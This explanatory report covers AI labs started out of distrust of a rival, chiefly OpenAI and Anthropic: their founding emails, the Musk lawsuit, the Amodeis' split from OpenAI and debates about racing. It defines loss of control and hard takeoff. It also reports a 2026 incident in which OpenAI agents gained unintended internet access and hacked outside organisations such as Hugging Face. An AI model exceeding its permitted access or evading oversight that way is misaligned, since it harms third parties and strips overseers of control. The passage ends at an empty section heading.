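# AI labs founded out of concern about a rival's safety, and their effect on competition

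## What the labs are, and what racing between them means

Several of the companies that build the most capable AI systems exist because their founders did not trust a company that was already building them. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others started OpenAI in December 2015, largely because they feared what Google might do with its AI laboratory, DeepMind. In January 2021 a group that had lost confidence in OpenAI's leadership started Anthropic. Both companies now compete with Google and each other for customers, staff and computer chips. Their founders usually argue that advanced AI is coming whether or not they take part, so it is better to have a careful developer among the leaders. Critics answer that each additional developer gives the others a reason to hurry. Much of the disagreement depends on how these companies work and what people mean by "safety" and "racing".

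### What a frontier lab does

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable at the time. Most such companies say they are working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of intellectual work. Companies define AGI differently, and the definition can matter commercially. Until April 2026, for example, a clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, its largest corporate backer, depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI.

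The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a research survey that more than 100 experts helped produce, describes the stages of building an AI system. Staff first gather and clean a huge amount of text, images and other data. In pre-training, they run a neural network on that data and adjust the network's billions or trillions of internal settings until it has learned the patterns in the data. This takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. In post-training, people or automatic checkers score the model's answers, and the lab adjusts the model to give more answers like those that score well. Engineers then add filters and software tools and release the system to users.

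The lab also needs chips every time somebody uses the finished model, and recent models need more of them because they work through problems in written steps before answering. Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026, ahead of its stock-market listing. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026), the company spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion on serving paying customers. Anthropic does not disclose how much went to training, research and internal use, but Tom's Hardware estimates at least $5.93 billion. The company runs its chips as one pool and told investors that customers want more than it can supply, so serving customers leaves fewer chips for research.

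Building a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Bengio and colleagues estimate that this cost has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020, a rate that would take the largest training runs past $1 billion by 2027. Labs also have to order hardware long before they know what their next model will do. Journalists who read Anthropic's filing disagree on how much it has promised to spend, presumably because they counted different contracts. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion in future leases, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives its figure in the title, and Tom's Hardware reports roughly $800 billion. Even the lowest is more than 3,000 times the $124 million that Anthropic raised in its first announced funding round, in May 2021. Founders who start a lab out of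 distrust must raise sums this large from investors or a large technology company, and then earn enough to justify them.

Few specialists can run such a project, and investors value them highly. Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever started in June 2024, reached a valuation of $30 billion the following March with about 20 employees and no revenue. Specialists who leave a lab also take their know-how with them. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, had worked at OpenAI on scaling laws, which describe how a model's abilities improve as its developers train it on more data. He and several colleagues left in December 2020 and launched their own company about four weeks later, according to Mint's *Anthropic IPO*. A disagreement inside one lab can thus produce a second lab within a month, even if the second needs years to catch up. In this report, the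 new lab is called the entrant, and the labs already in the field when it arrives are called the incumbents.

### Two worries that share the name "safety"

Founders who say that a rival is unsafe may have either of two things in mind.

One is loss of control, which Bengio and colleagues define as a situation in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. A system would need the ability to evade oversight and carry out long plans, a tendency to use that ability against people's wishes, and the opportunity to do so, such as through access to the internet or critical infrastructure. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Some think human extinction is a plausible result, while others think that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch the problem in time. In February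 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged from evidence published before December 2025 that existing systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities but fell well short of what was required.

Events since then have cast some doubt on that judgement. In mid-2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) gained internet access that the company had not intended and hacked outside organisations, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI could still move to contain them, so the episode does not meet the definition, but the agents did get past limits that a leading developer had set. In its IPO prospectus, Anthropic warns that AI could evolve beyond the ability of "humans to understand and control", as quoted in Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus*.

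The other worry is that AI will do exactly what its owner wants, giving a single person or company enough power to dominate everyone else. OpenAI's founders had this in mind when they wrote in 2015 that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". It also explains why founders care so much about who appoints the board. Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the right to elect a majority of its directors. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's filing, concludes that the founders will nonetheless largely run Anthropic through a special share, and that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". His complaint makes sense only if the two worries are distinct, because trustees may be excellent at restraining a chief executive but have no particular skill at judging whether a model is about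 to escape its controls.

The remedies for these two fears can conflict. A second developer helps almost by definition if the fear is that Google alone will own AGI, even if that developer is no more careful than Google. But if the fear is an uncontrollable system, a second developer adds more models that might go wrong and perhaps leaves less time to test any of them. A single cautious monopolist could test for as long as it wanted, but it would concentrate power more than any company ever has. The worries partly overlap, since a person with sole command of a powerful system could also deliberately direct it to escape everyone else's control. Still, founding a lab that eases one worry may well worsen the other, so an argument based on the first needs further support before it can be applied to the second.

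### Racing and lead

Racing means developing or releasing AI systems faster, or with less precaution, than a lab would choose if it had no rivals. A lab's lead is how far ahead of the next lab its capability is, measured in time. The lab could delay by up to that long to take precautions without being overtaken.

Suppose a lab begins training a model in January, finishes at the end of June and wants three months to test it. A rival will release an equally good model at the end of July, so the lab has a one-month lead. If the lab tests for only that month and releases at the end of July to avoid falling behind, it is racing, because it has given up two months of testing. Suppose instead that there is no rival, and a better training method has the same model ready at the end of March. The lab tests for the full three months and releases at the end of June. The public gets the model a month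 earlier than in the first case, but the lab has not raced, because it gave up no testing.

A run of quick releases is weak evidence of racing, because outsiders almost never know what schedule a lab would have kept without rivals. Better evidence includes a shortened test, a launch moved up in the week of a rival's announcement, or an internal message in which staff cite a rival as the reason for hurrying.

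Bengio and colleagues point out that many of the harms from AI fall on third parties, so even a company with no competitors has too little reason to spend money preventing them. Competition adds to this problem because a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious one. Anyone who blames a new lab for a drop in safety therefore has to show that competition caused it.

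Leads are also hard to measure, because the leading companies use more capable systems internally than they sell. A lead can shrink quickly, too. In distillation, developers train a model on a stronger model's answers, and researchers have produced highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation needs a stronger model to copy, so it helps followers close the gap but cannot move the frontier forward.

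A lead might instead grow if AI systems come to do much of the work of building their successors. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a plan to bring this about, which the company calls "closing the loop", and reports its claim that it will lose to its rivals if it does not succeed in this. The company is telling investors that competitors affect its research programme, but this is only modest evidence of racing as defined here. In a prospectus, lawyers list the ways a business might fail, and Anthropic might well pursue the same research without rivals.

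Under unilateral restraint, one lab slows down while the others remain free to choose their own speed, as would happen if the lab in the example took its full three months and let the rival go ahead for two of them. A common rule applies to all the labs, such as a law requiring three months of testing from both. As Mowshowitz reads its filing, Anthropic will admit outside evaluators unilaterally but will pace its development only if the whole industry does so.

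### Which foundings count

In this report, a safety-motivated founding means starting a new AI developer mainly because the founders think an existing one cannot be trusted to build advanced AI safely or govern it well. Nearly every AI company claims to be responsible, so that claim alone is not enough. The founders must have named a specific rival, at the time of the founding or in documents from then, and then built models that compete with that rival's. The evidence must date from the founding because founders retell their reasons later, when they are recruiting, raising money or suing one another. The definition excludes people who responded to the same distrust by starting a research institute or a campaign, since they did not add a competitor.

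| Lab | Start | Rival the founders distrusted | Evidence from the time | Competing models | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 2010; Google bought it in 2014 | None | None | Yes, now the Gemini series | No: it is the incumbent that later founders feared |
| OpenAI | December 2015 | Google and DeepMind | Founders' private emails; the public launch statement accused nobody | Yes, the GPT series | Good |
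| Anthropic | January 2021 | OpenAI | Departure from OpenAI in December 2020 after disputes with its leaders; early public statements dwelt on research aims | Yes, Claude, on sale since March 2023 | Good, though the fullest accounts of the dispute came later |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 2023 | OpenAI and Google | Musk's public interviews that year | Yes, Grok | Partial: he complained of political bias as much as of danger |
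| Safe Superintelligence | June 2024 | OpenAI | Sutskever's vote in November 2023 to remove Altman as OpenAI's chief executive; the launch statement criticised commercial pressure in general | None on the market by mid-2026 | Partial: a rival in aim, not yet in products |

The wording of the test matters most for Anthropic. Its May 2021 announcement said its purpose was to build AI systems that people could better understand and control, according to Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* (2026). This expresses a worry about losing control of AI but does not accuse OpenAI of anything. The founders' conduct is partial evidence that OpenAI's safety concerned them, since they left together and set up a competitor within weeks. A reader who requires a public accusation from 2021 will still consider Anthropic a weaker case. Having worked at OpenAI is not enough to meet the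 test. Former OpenAI staff also started Thinking Machines Lab, whose launch statement made no case against OpenAI.

OpenAI, founded in 2015, is both on the list and the lab that the founders of the next three distrusted. Only OpenAI and Anthropic fit the description well, and two cases are too few to support any statistical conclusion about the effects of founding a lab for this reason. The list is also skewed because it omits people who distrusted a lab but stayed to argue, or left without founding another.

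None of this settles whether the founders meant what they said. The evidence for that lies in private messages and in what they gave up. Anthropic, for example, finished training its first Claude model in the summer of 2022 but held it back until the following March, saying that it wanted more safety testing and did not want to set off a race. Critics can point to the company's stock-market listing in November 2026, which valued it at around $1.5 trillion.

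Founders can be sincere about safety and still be wrong about whether starting a lab lowered the risk. A founder who believes in caution may shorten every other lab's lead by entering the field, while one who adopts strict testing only for publicity may push competitors to copy it. Judging the effect requires asking what would have happened without the lab: whether the same researchers would have stayed and changed the incumbent from inside, whether the same investors would have backed somebody less careful, and how fast the incumbents would have moved with one fewer rival.

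## How fear of Google DeepMind led to OpenAI

DeepMind's founders themselves worried about the dangers of AI. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started the company in London in 2010, and in a 2011 interview Legg ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century, just ahead of an engineered pathogen. When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, journalists reported that the founders had made an ethics board a condition of the sale. Google never published a list of its members. According to *Ego, Fear and Money*, a New York Times investigation from December 2023, the board met only once. Musk, who had invested in DeepMind before the sale, hosted the meeting at his rocket company, SpaceX. His chief of staff at the time later told the biographer Walter Isaacson that Musk came away convinced that Google would accept no real limit on its power. DeepMind's leaders kept asking Google for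 a more independent legal structure until the talks collapsed in 2021, the Wall Street Journal reported that year.

DeepMind's scientists did not ignore risk, but OpenAI's founders distrusted the people who would own and direct whatever the lab built, above all Google's co-founder Larry Page. Page and Musk had been close friends, and Musk said in a 2023 television interview that OpenAI exists because he thought Page was not taking AI safety seriously enough. The New York Times journalists describe an argument at a party where Page predicted that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete for resources and the best would win. Musk replied that the machines would destroy humanity. Page called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over digital forms of life.

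The journalists place this party in July 2015, but Isaacson dates the argument to 2013. If the later date is right, the quarrel cannot have given Musk the idea for a new lab, because by then he had already agreed to one. The two men may have argued about it more than once. Musk gave his best-known account of his motive in 2023, while launching a competitor to OpenAI, so the private messages from 2015 are better evidence.

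### Altman's proposal

Most of those messages became public because Musk sued OpenAI in 2024. The most important is an email that Altman sent him on 25 May 2015, which Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces from the court exhibits. Altman, who then ran the startup investment firm Y Combinator, wrote that he had been considering whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI and had concluded "almost definitely not". If AI was coming anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that Y Combinator could start a "Manhattan Project for AI" and guessed that many of the world's top 50 or so researchers would join. He proposed that the technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit, that staff could earn as much as at a successful startup, and that the project would obey and strongly support regulation. Musk answered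 within two hours that the idea was probably worth a conversation.

Altman's argument to Musk is only a few sentences long and skips some steps. He asked whether anyone could stop AI, but not whether anyone could slow it down. Even if nobody can prevent powerful AI, a new lab could make it arrive sooner, but Altman treated the arrival date as fixed. He also gave no reason for thinking that Google would be a bad owner, presumably because he expected Musk to agree. And he wanted the new lab to be first, which meant getting there before Google and was a much more demanding goal than having a careful lab among the leaders.

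His premise about recruiting is stronger. Very few people knew how to build such systems in 2015, so a new lab that hired many of them would have weakened Google directly. This is the most plausible way a small nonprofit could have affected a company as large as Google, and it explains why the founders emailed so often about hiring over the following year.

Altman sent a fuller plan on 24 June. The lab's mission would be to create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment". He described this as the distributed version of the future and the one that seemed safest, and wrote that safety should be "a first-class requirement". Five people would govern the project: Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Altman. A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. The five would decide what that meant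 when it was not obvious, which would give them a great deal of power under a plan intended to spread it. Musk replied that he agreed with everything.

Altman also mentioned a letter calling for AI regulation. He proposed holding it back until the lab was under way, then publishing it with a remark that the project had made him think about what limits the world needed.

### Competing with DeepMind for researchers

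Altman and Greg Brockman, who became OpenAI's president, originally planned to announce $100 million in funding. Musk told them that this would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending, and that they should announce $1 billion, with Musk covering whatever other donors did not. *OpenAI reveals emails showing Elon Musk backed its plans* (Metz and Ghaffary, 2024) reports OpenAI's statement that as a nonprofit it raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. OpenAI published these figures while defending itself against Musk's lawsuit, but the figure for Musk is consistent with the $38 million that his side later cited. The founders announced several times more than the nonprofit ever collected, partly to look like a serious rival to Google.

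In emails to Musk on 11 December 2015, the day OpenAI launched, Altman said he had just heard that DeepMind was going to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone at OpenAI the next day to try to kill it. He said DeepMind's people were cornering his recruits at NIPS, the field's main research conference, and asked to raise everyone's pay. The emails are evidence only of what Altman had heard, and even if he was right, DeepMind may have been doing nothing more than ordinary hiring. But they do show that OpenAI's founders already saw DeepMind as an opponent before the public had heard of their lab.

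Musk, OpenAI's most prominent backer, became more anxious about DeepMind after the launch. In February 2016, when OpenAI was barely two months old, he estimated that DeepMind's chance of creating a true general intelligence might pass 10 percent within two or three years. He therefore wanted OpenAI to work with "a high sense of urgency" and achieve something significant within six to nine months, so that talented people would take notice. A few days later he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* reproduces this and other messages from the court filings.

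### The fight over who would control OpenAI

By the summer of 2017, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, had concluded that computing power would decide which lab succeeded. In an email on 12 July, he argued that breakthroughs had usually come from models that take 7 to 10 days to train. He thought researchers lose track of experiments that take much longer, and choose a bigger model when training takes less time. Faster machines would therefore make more discoveries possible. He estimated that Google Brain, Google's other main AI group, had about 100,000 of the necessary chips. OpenAI needed far more money than its donors were giving. The next day, Brockman reported that Musk thought the nonprofit form had been right at the start but might no longer be, and that Brockman and Sutskever agreed.

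The founders then negotiated over a for-profit company. Brockman understood that Musk was nearly immovable on owning 50 to 60 percent of it. On 13 September Musk proposed that he appoint four directors and that Sutskever, Brockman and Altman hold three other seats. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company" but that this would change quickly. He expected the board to grow to 12 or 16 people. On a board of 16, his four seats would give him 25 percent of the votes.

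But Musk could have prevented that growth. Under his proposal, a new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed, so any two of his four appointees could have kept the board at seven, where he would have had a majority. Musk described the plan as approximate and said he was very tired when he wrote it, so he may not have intended this. He also wrote that if everyone else on the board was truly against him, he and his allies should probably lose.

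Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk and Altman a week later, in an email with the subject line "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he did not want such control, but the negotiation had convinced them that it mattered greatly to him. For example, he had insisted on becoming chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, even though he said he hated the job. They said OpenAI existed to avoid "an AGI dictatorship", which Musk feared Hassabis might create. They shared that fear, and thought it made no sense to respond by creating a company in which Musk could become the dictator.

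They were wary of Altman as well, asking why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, whether AGI was truly his main motivation, and how it was connected to his political goals. They also admitted that the prospect of making money within two or three years had led them to neglect the question of control.

Musk replied nine minutes after they sent it. He called the email the final straw, told them to either start something on their own or continue as a nonprofit, and stopped his funding until they made a firm commitment to stay. Altman wrote the next morning that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. He also told Shivon Zilis, an adviser close to Musk, that the for-profit plan had irked "Holden". Transformer takes this to be Holden Karnofsky, who sat on OpenAI's board and led Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work that had given OpenAI $30 million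 that year.

The argument over Google resumed in January 2018. Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI to run AI at Musk's car company Tesla, sent Musk a chart of papers submitted to a leading conference. Google had 83, and the strongest universities had 20 to 30 each. Musk told OpenAI's leaders that they were on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". Karpathy agreed that OpenAI could not raise enough money to compete. He added that continuing to publish its research in that position might be "making things worse", because Google could copy every advance and apply it at a larger scale. This is one of very few places in the emails where anyone considers that OpenAI might strengthen the company it was founded to oppose.

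Karpathy suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla. Musk agreed, writing that even then OpenAI's chance of becoming a counterweight to Google was small but not zero. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever refused, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026), and Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. That December he told them that without dramatic change they had a 0 percent chance of being relevant next to Google, and that they needed billions of dollars a year immediately. OpenAI created a for-profit arm the following March and soon took a large investment from Microsoft. Musk started a competitor, xAI, in 2023.

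### Accidents, power and other motives

The founders' emails most often describe the danger that one person or company will control AGI. In April 2016 Musk told an aide that OpenAI's purpose was to approach AI with caution and make sure that no one company or person controlled its power. The fear that Hassabis would become a dictator is of the same kind, and it assumes the AI would obey him. By contrast, Musk's quarrel with Page was about whether humanity would survive. Musk seems to have held both worries, but he wrote to his colleagues mainly about who would control AGI.

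The founders did discuss accidents. In November 2015 Altman proposed a bylaw requiring researchers to get the board's consent before releasing any technology that might endanger humanity. The fullest discussion came in January 2016, when someone whose name is blacked out in the released emails sent Musk a blog essay, *Should AI Be Open?* Its main concern was a hard takeoff, in which an AI improves so fast that nobody has time to correct its mistakes. Sutskever conceded that if this happened, and if safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous with enough hardware. He said OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. Musk replied "Yup", as Metz and Ghaffary also report. So within a month of the launch, prompted by an outsider, two founders had privately accepted a serious safety objection to the openness they were advertising.

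In March 2016, Brockman prepared an answer for a journalist in which he suggested that many AI agents of about equal ability could keep any one bad actor in check, though he added that he did not claim to have all the answers. His suggestion is a reasonable reply to the fear of a tyrant with a single powerful machine, but it does not help if developers cannot control the agents, because the agents meant to restrain the bad actor would then also be dangerous.

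The emails are an incomplete record. Lawyers chose many of them to support one side of a lawsuit, and OpenAI published others for the same purpose. The founders also talked in person and by telephone, where they may have discussed accidents at length. Disputes about ownership and board seats tend to produce more emails than shared worries do, so counting messages probably exaggerates how much the founders cared about power compared with safety.

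There is also good evidence of motives that had little to do with either danger. Some of the public idealism was meant to attract staff. Musk wrote three days before the launch that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent". Sutskever defended sharing research partly because it helped recruitment, and in January 2018 Brockman called the moral high ground "our biggest tool". Recruiting this way is compatible with sincerity, since OpenAI wanted researchers who cared about the mission.

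The founders' ambition is harder to separate from their fear. Someone who wants to do the most important work in the world can usually find a reason to distrust whoever is already doing it. The released emails contain no serious discussion of joining DeepMind or pressing Google to revive its ethics board. Musk's conduct in 2017 and 2018 also suggests that fear of one-man control was not his only motive, because that fear should have made him welcome limits on his own power. He believed, roughly, that OpenAI needed a strong leader to have any chance against Google, but anyone who wanted control could give the same justification.

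At least at the beginning, greed explains the founders' decisions less well than fear of Google does. OpenAI first offered the founding team salaries of $175,000, and Brockman noted that Facebook's AI lab had verbally offered one of them, Wojciech Zaremba, about $1.25 million a year. Sutskever gave up a very large income at Google. Musk donated tens of millions of dollars to a nonprofit in which he owned no shares. By 2017 Sutskever and Brockman were admitting that money had affected their judgement, although in the same email they offered to give up their equity and make themselves easy to fire. Musk's fear of Google looks genuine, since he expressed it privately and consistently for three years, but it is a much weaker explanation for his wanting to run a rival lab than for his wanting one to exist.

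### What the trial settled

Musk's lawsuit went to trial in Oakland, California, on 27 April 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud*, he said Altman and Brockman "stole a charity" by using his early support for a nonprofit to get rich from a company. He wanted them to be removed and more than $100 billion to be paid to OpenAI's nonprofit arm. On 18 May the nine jurors unanimously found that he had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it the same day and dismissed the claims.

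The jurors never decided whether OpenAI had broken a promise. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), a legal commentary in Chinese, explains that the first question on the verdict form was whether each claim was late, and that jurors who answered yes did not need to consider the rest. International Business Times reports that the cut-off dates ran from August 2021 to August 2022, depending on the claim. A finding that any harm to Musk happened before those dates does not show whether OpenAI betrayed its founding purpose or did nothing wrong.

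OpenAI argued that it had never promised to remain a nonprofit forever and that Musk sued because he could not have sole control, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Its lawyers also said that his donations came with no conditions, that he had himself proposed a for-profit company under his control, and that OpenAI had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). Fear of Google had also been the reason for founding OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015.

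The emails partly support each side. Musk suggested an ordinary corporation with a parallel nonprofit as early as November 2015, and he negotiated for majority ownership in 2017, so he did not object to profit in principle. But when those talks failed, he told the others to continue as a nonprofit or leave, and Altman said he was enthusiastic about continuing. Musk can fairly say that he stayed involved with OpenAI on that understanding. The jurors did not reach the question of whether this was a binding promise.

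The trial revealed little new about the founders' fear of AI itself. Gonzalez Rogers made clear early on that she did not want a debate about the technology's dangers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk*, and much of the most striking testimony concerned Altman's brief removal in 2023.

Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States. Other parts of the case are still open, so on 19 May he first asked the judge for a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost. According to Mondaq, whose account runs to at least 10 August 2026, she had not issued one and Musk had not filed a notice of appeal. The Ninth Circuit appeal that International Business Times describes is in a different lawsuit, in which xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing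 trade secrets.

NDTV Profit's *Musk-Altman Judge Sends OpenAI Battle To Mediator* reports that in July Gonzalez Rogers appointed a retired federal judge, R. David Proctor, to mediate. Musk's antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims against him were still pending. The mediation covers the whole dispute, so a settlement could prevent any court from ruling on what OpenAI's founders promised.

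## How distrust of OpenAI led to Anthropic and later labs

Dario Amodei, a senior researcher at OpenAI, had already thought about quitting when Musk left the board in February 2018. Amodei had resisted Brockman's attempts to recruit him for the founding team in 2015, then joined in mid-2016 and later became head of research. His sister Daniela joined in 2018 and rose to vice president of safety and policy. The siblings left together in December 2020 to start Anthropic.

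Keach Hagey and Berber Jin give the most detailed account of the split in a March 2026 Wall Street Journal article, which the Greek newspaper To Vima republished. They interviewed current and former staff of both companies and people close to the leaders. They accept that Anthropic's founders worried about safety, but also describe a long struggle over power and credit. Many of their sources had a side to defend, because by then the two companies were bitter rivals preparing to go public.

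### Four years of quarrels

In the autumn of 2017 an ethics and policy adviser whom Amodei had hired suggested that OpenAI could coordinate AI companies and eventually help bring about an international agreement on advanced AI. According to Hagey and Jin, this gave Brockman the idea of raising money by selling AGI to governments. When Amodei asked which ones, Brockman named the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council, so as not to upset the balance between them. Amodei thought that selling AGI to Russia and China was close to treason, and considered resigning. OpenAI's leaders discussed the idea only briefly. Of the quarrels Hagey and Jin describe, this one had the most to do with the dangers of AI, but it concerned who would own the technology rather than whether anyone could control it.

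Most of the other complaints were about colleagues. In 2017 Musk asked for a list of what each employee had contributed, and between 10 and 20 percent of the 60 staff then lost their jobs, which Amodei thought needlessly cruel. After Musk left, Amodei agreed to stay if Brockman and Sutskever were not in charge, and Altman accepted. Amodei then learned that Altman had told Brockman and Sutskever they could fire him if they thought he was doing a bad job. The two promises do not strictly contradict each other, but the power to fire the chief executive would still leave them partly in charge.

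Amodei also refused to let Brockman work on the language models that became the GPT series. Daniela, who co-led that project, offered to step down rather than accept Brockman, and Altman and Brockman reluctantly gave way. Amodei felt that Altman played down his contribution, and was angry to learn that Altman and Brockman were going to meet Barack Obama without him. When Altman promoted Amodei in 2019, he promised the board that Amodei would get as much publicity as Brockman and Sutskever. He also told the board that Amodei had agreed not to "denigrate projects he doesn't believe in".

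A few months later Altman accused the Amodeis of encouraging colleagues to send the board negative reports about him, and said another executive had told him so. Daniela called in the executive, who had no idea what Altman was talking about. Altman then denied having said it, and the siblings began shouting at him.

In a formal review in March 2020, Brockman also complained that Daniela abused her power by creating bureaucracy to get her way. Altman, who saw the review in advance, called it "tough but fair", and Daniela rebutted it point by point. Brockman could reasonably feel that two siblings had shut him, a co-founder, out of the company's most important project. Hagey and Jin do not describe the procedures he objected to, so these may have been safety precautions or ordinary office politics.

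Late in 2020 Altman went to Amodei's house to ask him to stay. Amodei replied that he would need to report directly to the board and could not work with Brockman. He might have wanted to report to the board because he believed Altman misled people, or because he was ambitious and wanted to answer to nobody else. His refusal to work with Brockman is harder to explain by safety concerns alone, although the plan to sell AGI would have given him some reason for it.

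### What the founders have said about leaving

Neither side criticised the other in public at first. OpenAI (2020) announced the departure on 29 December, saying that Amodei had always shared its goal of responsible AI and that his new project would probably do less product development and more research. It quoted his farewell to staff, in which he thanked Altman and said that everyone in the field had to work together. Altman added that OpenAI's focus on safety research had "never been stronger".

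The first press explanation for the founders' split from OpenAI was commercial. In May 2021 the Financial Times cited two people familiar with the split, who said it followed differences over OpenAI's direction after Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. Matuschak's research notes, *Anthropic AI*, include both this explanation and a milder one from Daniela Amodei, who said in 2022 that the founders had simply wanted to get a group together for one focused kind of research.

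Dario Amodei has since put more weight on trust. He says he left because he no longer believed OpenAI's leaders were sincere, not because of technical disagreements, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO talks about being labeled a doomer*. In June 2026 he told Bloomberg that there was no point arguing when "you don't have the same vision and you don't trust them", as Business Today's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei on why he left OpenAI* (2026) reports. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he denied leaving over the Microsoft deal or because he opposed selling products, and pointed out that he had helped to commercialise GPT-3.

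That denial is hard to reconcile with a memo Amodei wrote in his last weeks at OpenAI. According to Hagey and Jin, he divided AI companies into "market" companies, which try to improve the world by selling useful products, and "public-good" companies, which do safety research and address the dangers and opportunities of AGI. He put OpenAI in the first group and thought the ideal mix was 75 percent public good and 25 percent market. He clearly cared about commercial direction in 2020, but by 2024 he was running a company with billions of dollars from Amazon and Google, so he had a reason to play this down. He may also have meant only that he accepted selling products but wanted them to matter less.

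*Gods and Demons*, a chapter of Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025), partly reconciles the two versions. In her account, the Microsoft deal mattered because Altman had not been open about it. She also describes him as habitually telling people what they wanted to hear, so they agreed to things and discovered too late that he had misled them. Because the Amodeis believed AI might devastate civilisation, they saw this as a threat to humanity and not just typical behaviour for a Silicon Valley executive.

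The case for leaving depends on this step from Altman's character to humanity's safety. Outsiders cannot inspect a lab's models, and even its board mostly learns about them from the chief executive, so a chief executive who shades the truth about a contract might also shade it about a dangerous test result. But people who have lost an internal power struggle have a strong incentive to describe their opponent's faults as a danger to the world. These stories show Altman being evasive, but none shows him hiding a risk posed by a model. The models of 2020 were also too weak to really test how he would handle a dangerous one.

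Better evidence came from people who stayed at OpenAI. They had gained nothing from the split, but three years later they were making roughly the same complaint about Altman. In November 2023 OpenAI's board removed him, and OpenAI announced that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Fortune (2025) reports that Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, had told staff she was not comfortable with Altman leading them to AGI, and that Sutskever did not think Altman should have "the finger on the button". Fortune takes these remarks from Hao, who is also an important source for the Amodeis' complaints, but the board's announcement does not depend on her reporting.

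Amodei had led the GPT-3 project and did not object to building bigger models. Hao describes him as favouring fast development while holding back the technology's spread. She writes that several of the methods that later made OpenAI successful began as safety projects, including scaling laws and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers. The founders therefore left with much of the knowledge needed to build a rival to GPT-3 and had no objection in principle to building one.

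### Who paid for Anthropic

On 28 May 2021 Anthropic (2021) announced that it had raised $124 million. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder and earlier investor in DeepMind, led the round. The other named investors were James McClave, Eric Schmidt, the Center for Emerging Risk Research and Dustin Moskovitz, whom Altman had proposed in 2015 as one of OpenAI's five governors. Schmidt, who used to run Google, put in tens of millions of dollars, according to The New Indian Express' *Five things to know about Anthropic*.

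Several of these people were already worried about AI. Tallinn and Moskovitz were major donors to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good and ranks runaway AI among the world's gravest problems. Moskovitz's fortune funded Open Philanthropy, which was led by Daniela Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky. Hao reports estimates that the movement's funding for AI safety research passed $100 million in 2021, after averaging less than half that over the previous seven years. Anthropic's first round was therefore about as large as a year of the movement's spending on the subject, although the company's backers were buying shares, not donating.

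Tallinn has since explained why he invested in AI despite fearing it. He thinks Anthropic's founders could easily have raised as much from ordinary venture capitalists, perhaps at a better price, but chose sympathetic investors to keep the profit motive out of their early strategy. If he is right, refusing to invest would have changed little except who owned Anthropic. He has an obvious interest in believing this, and his argument is less certain for early 2021, nearly two years before ChatGPT made investors desperate to own AI companies. It is very plausible for any well-known team that has left a leading lab since then.

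Taking money from sympathetic investors carried its own risks. When Anthropic had about 40 employees, the crypto billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried led its second funding round, announced in 2022. He said that effective altruism had persuaded him to get rich so he could give the money away. He invested $500 million through his exchange, FTX, in exchange for non-voting shares. FTX collapsed that November, a court later sent him to prison for fraud, and the stake was sold for $884 million to repay FTX's customers, according to The New Indian Express. Anthropic probably avoided a good deal of trouble because he had no votes. Its two largest backers are now Amazon and Google's parent company, Alphabet.

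### Musk and Sutskever start their own labs

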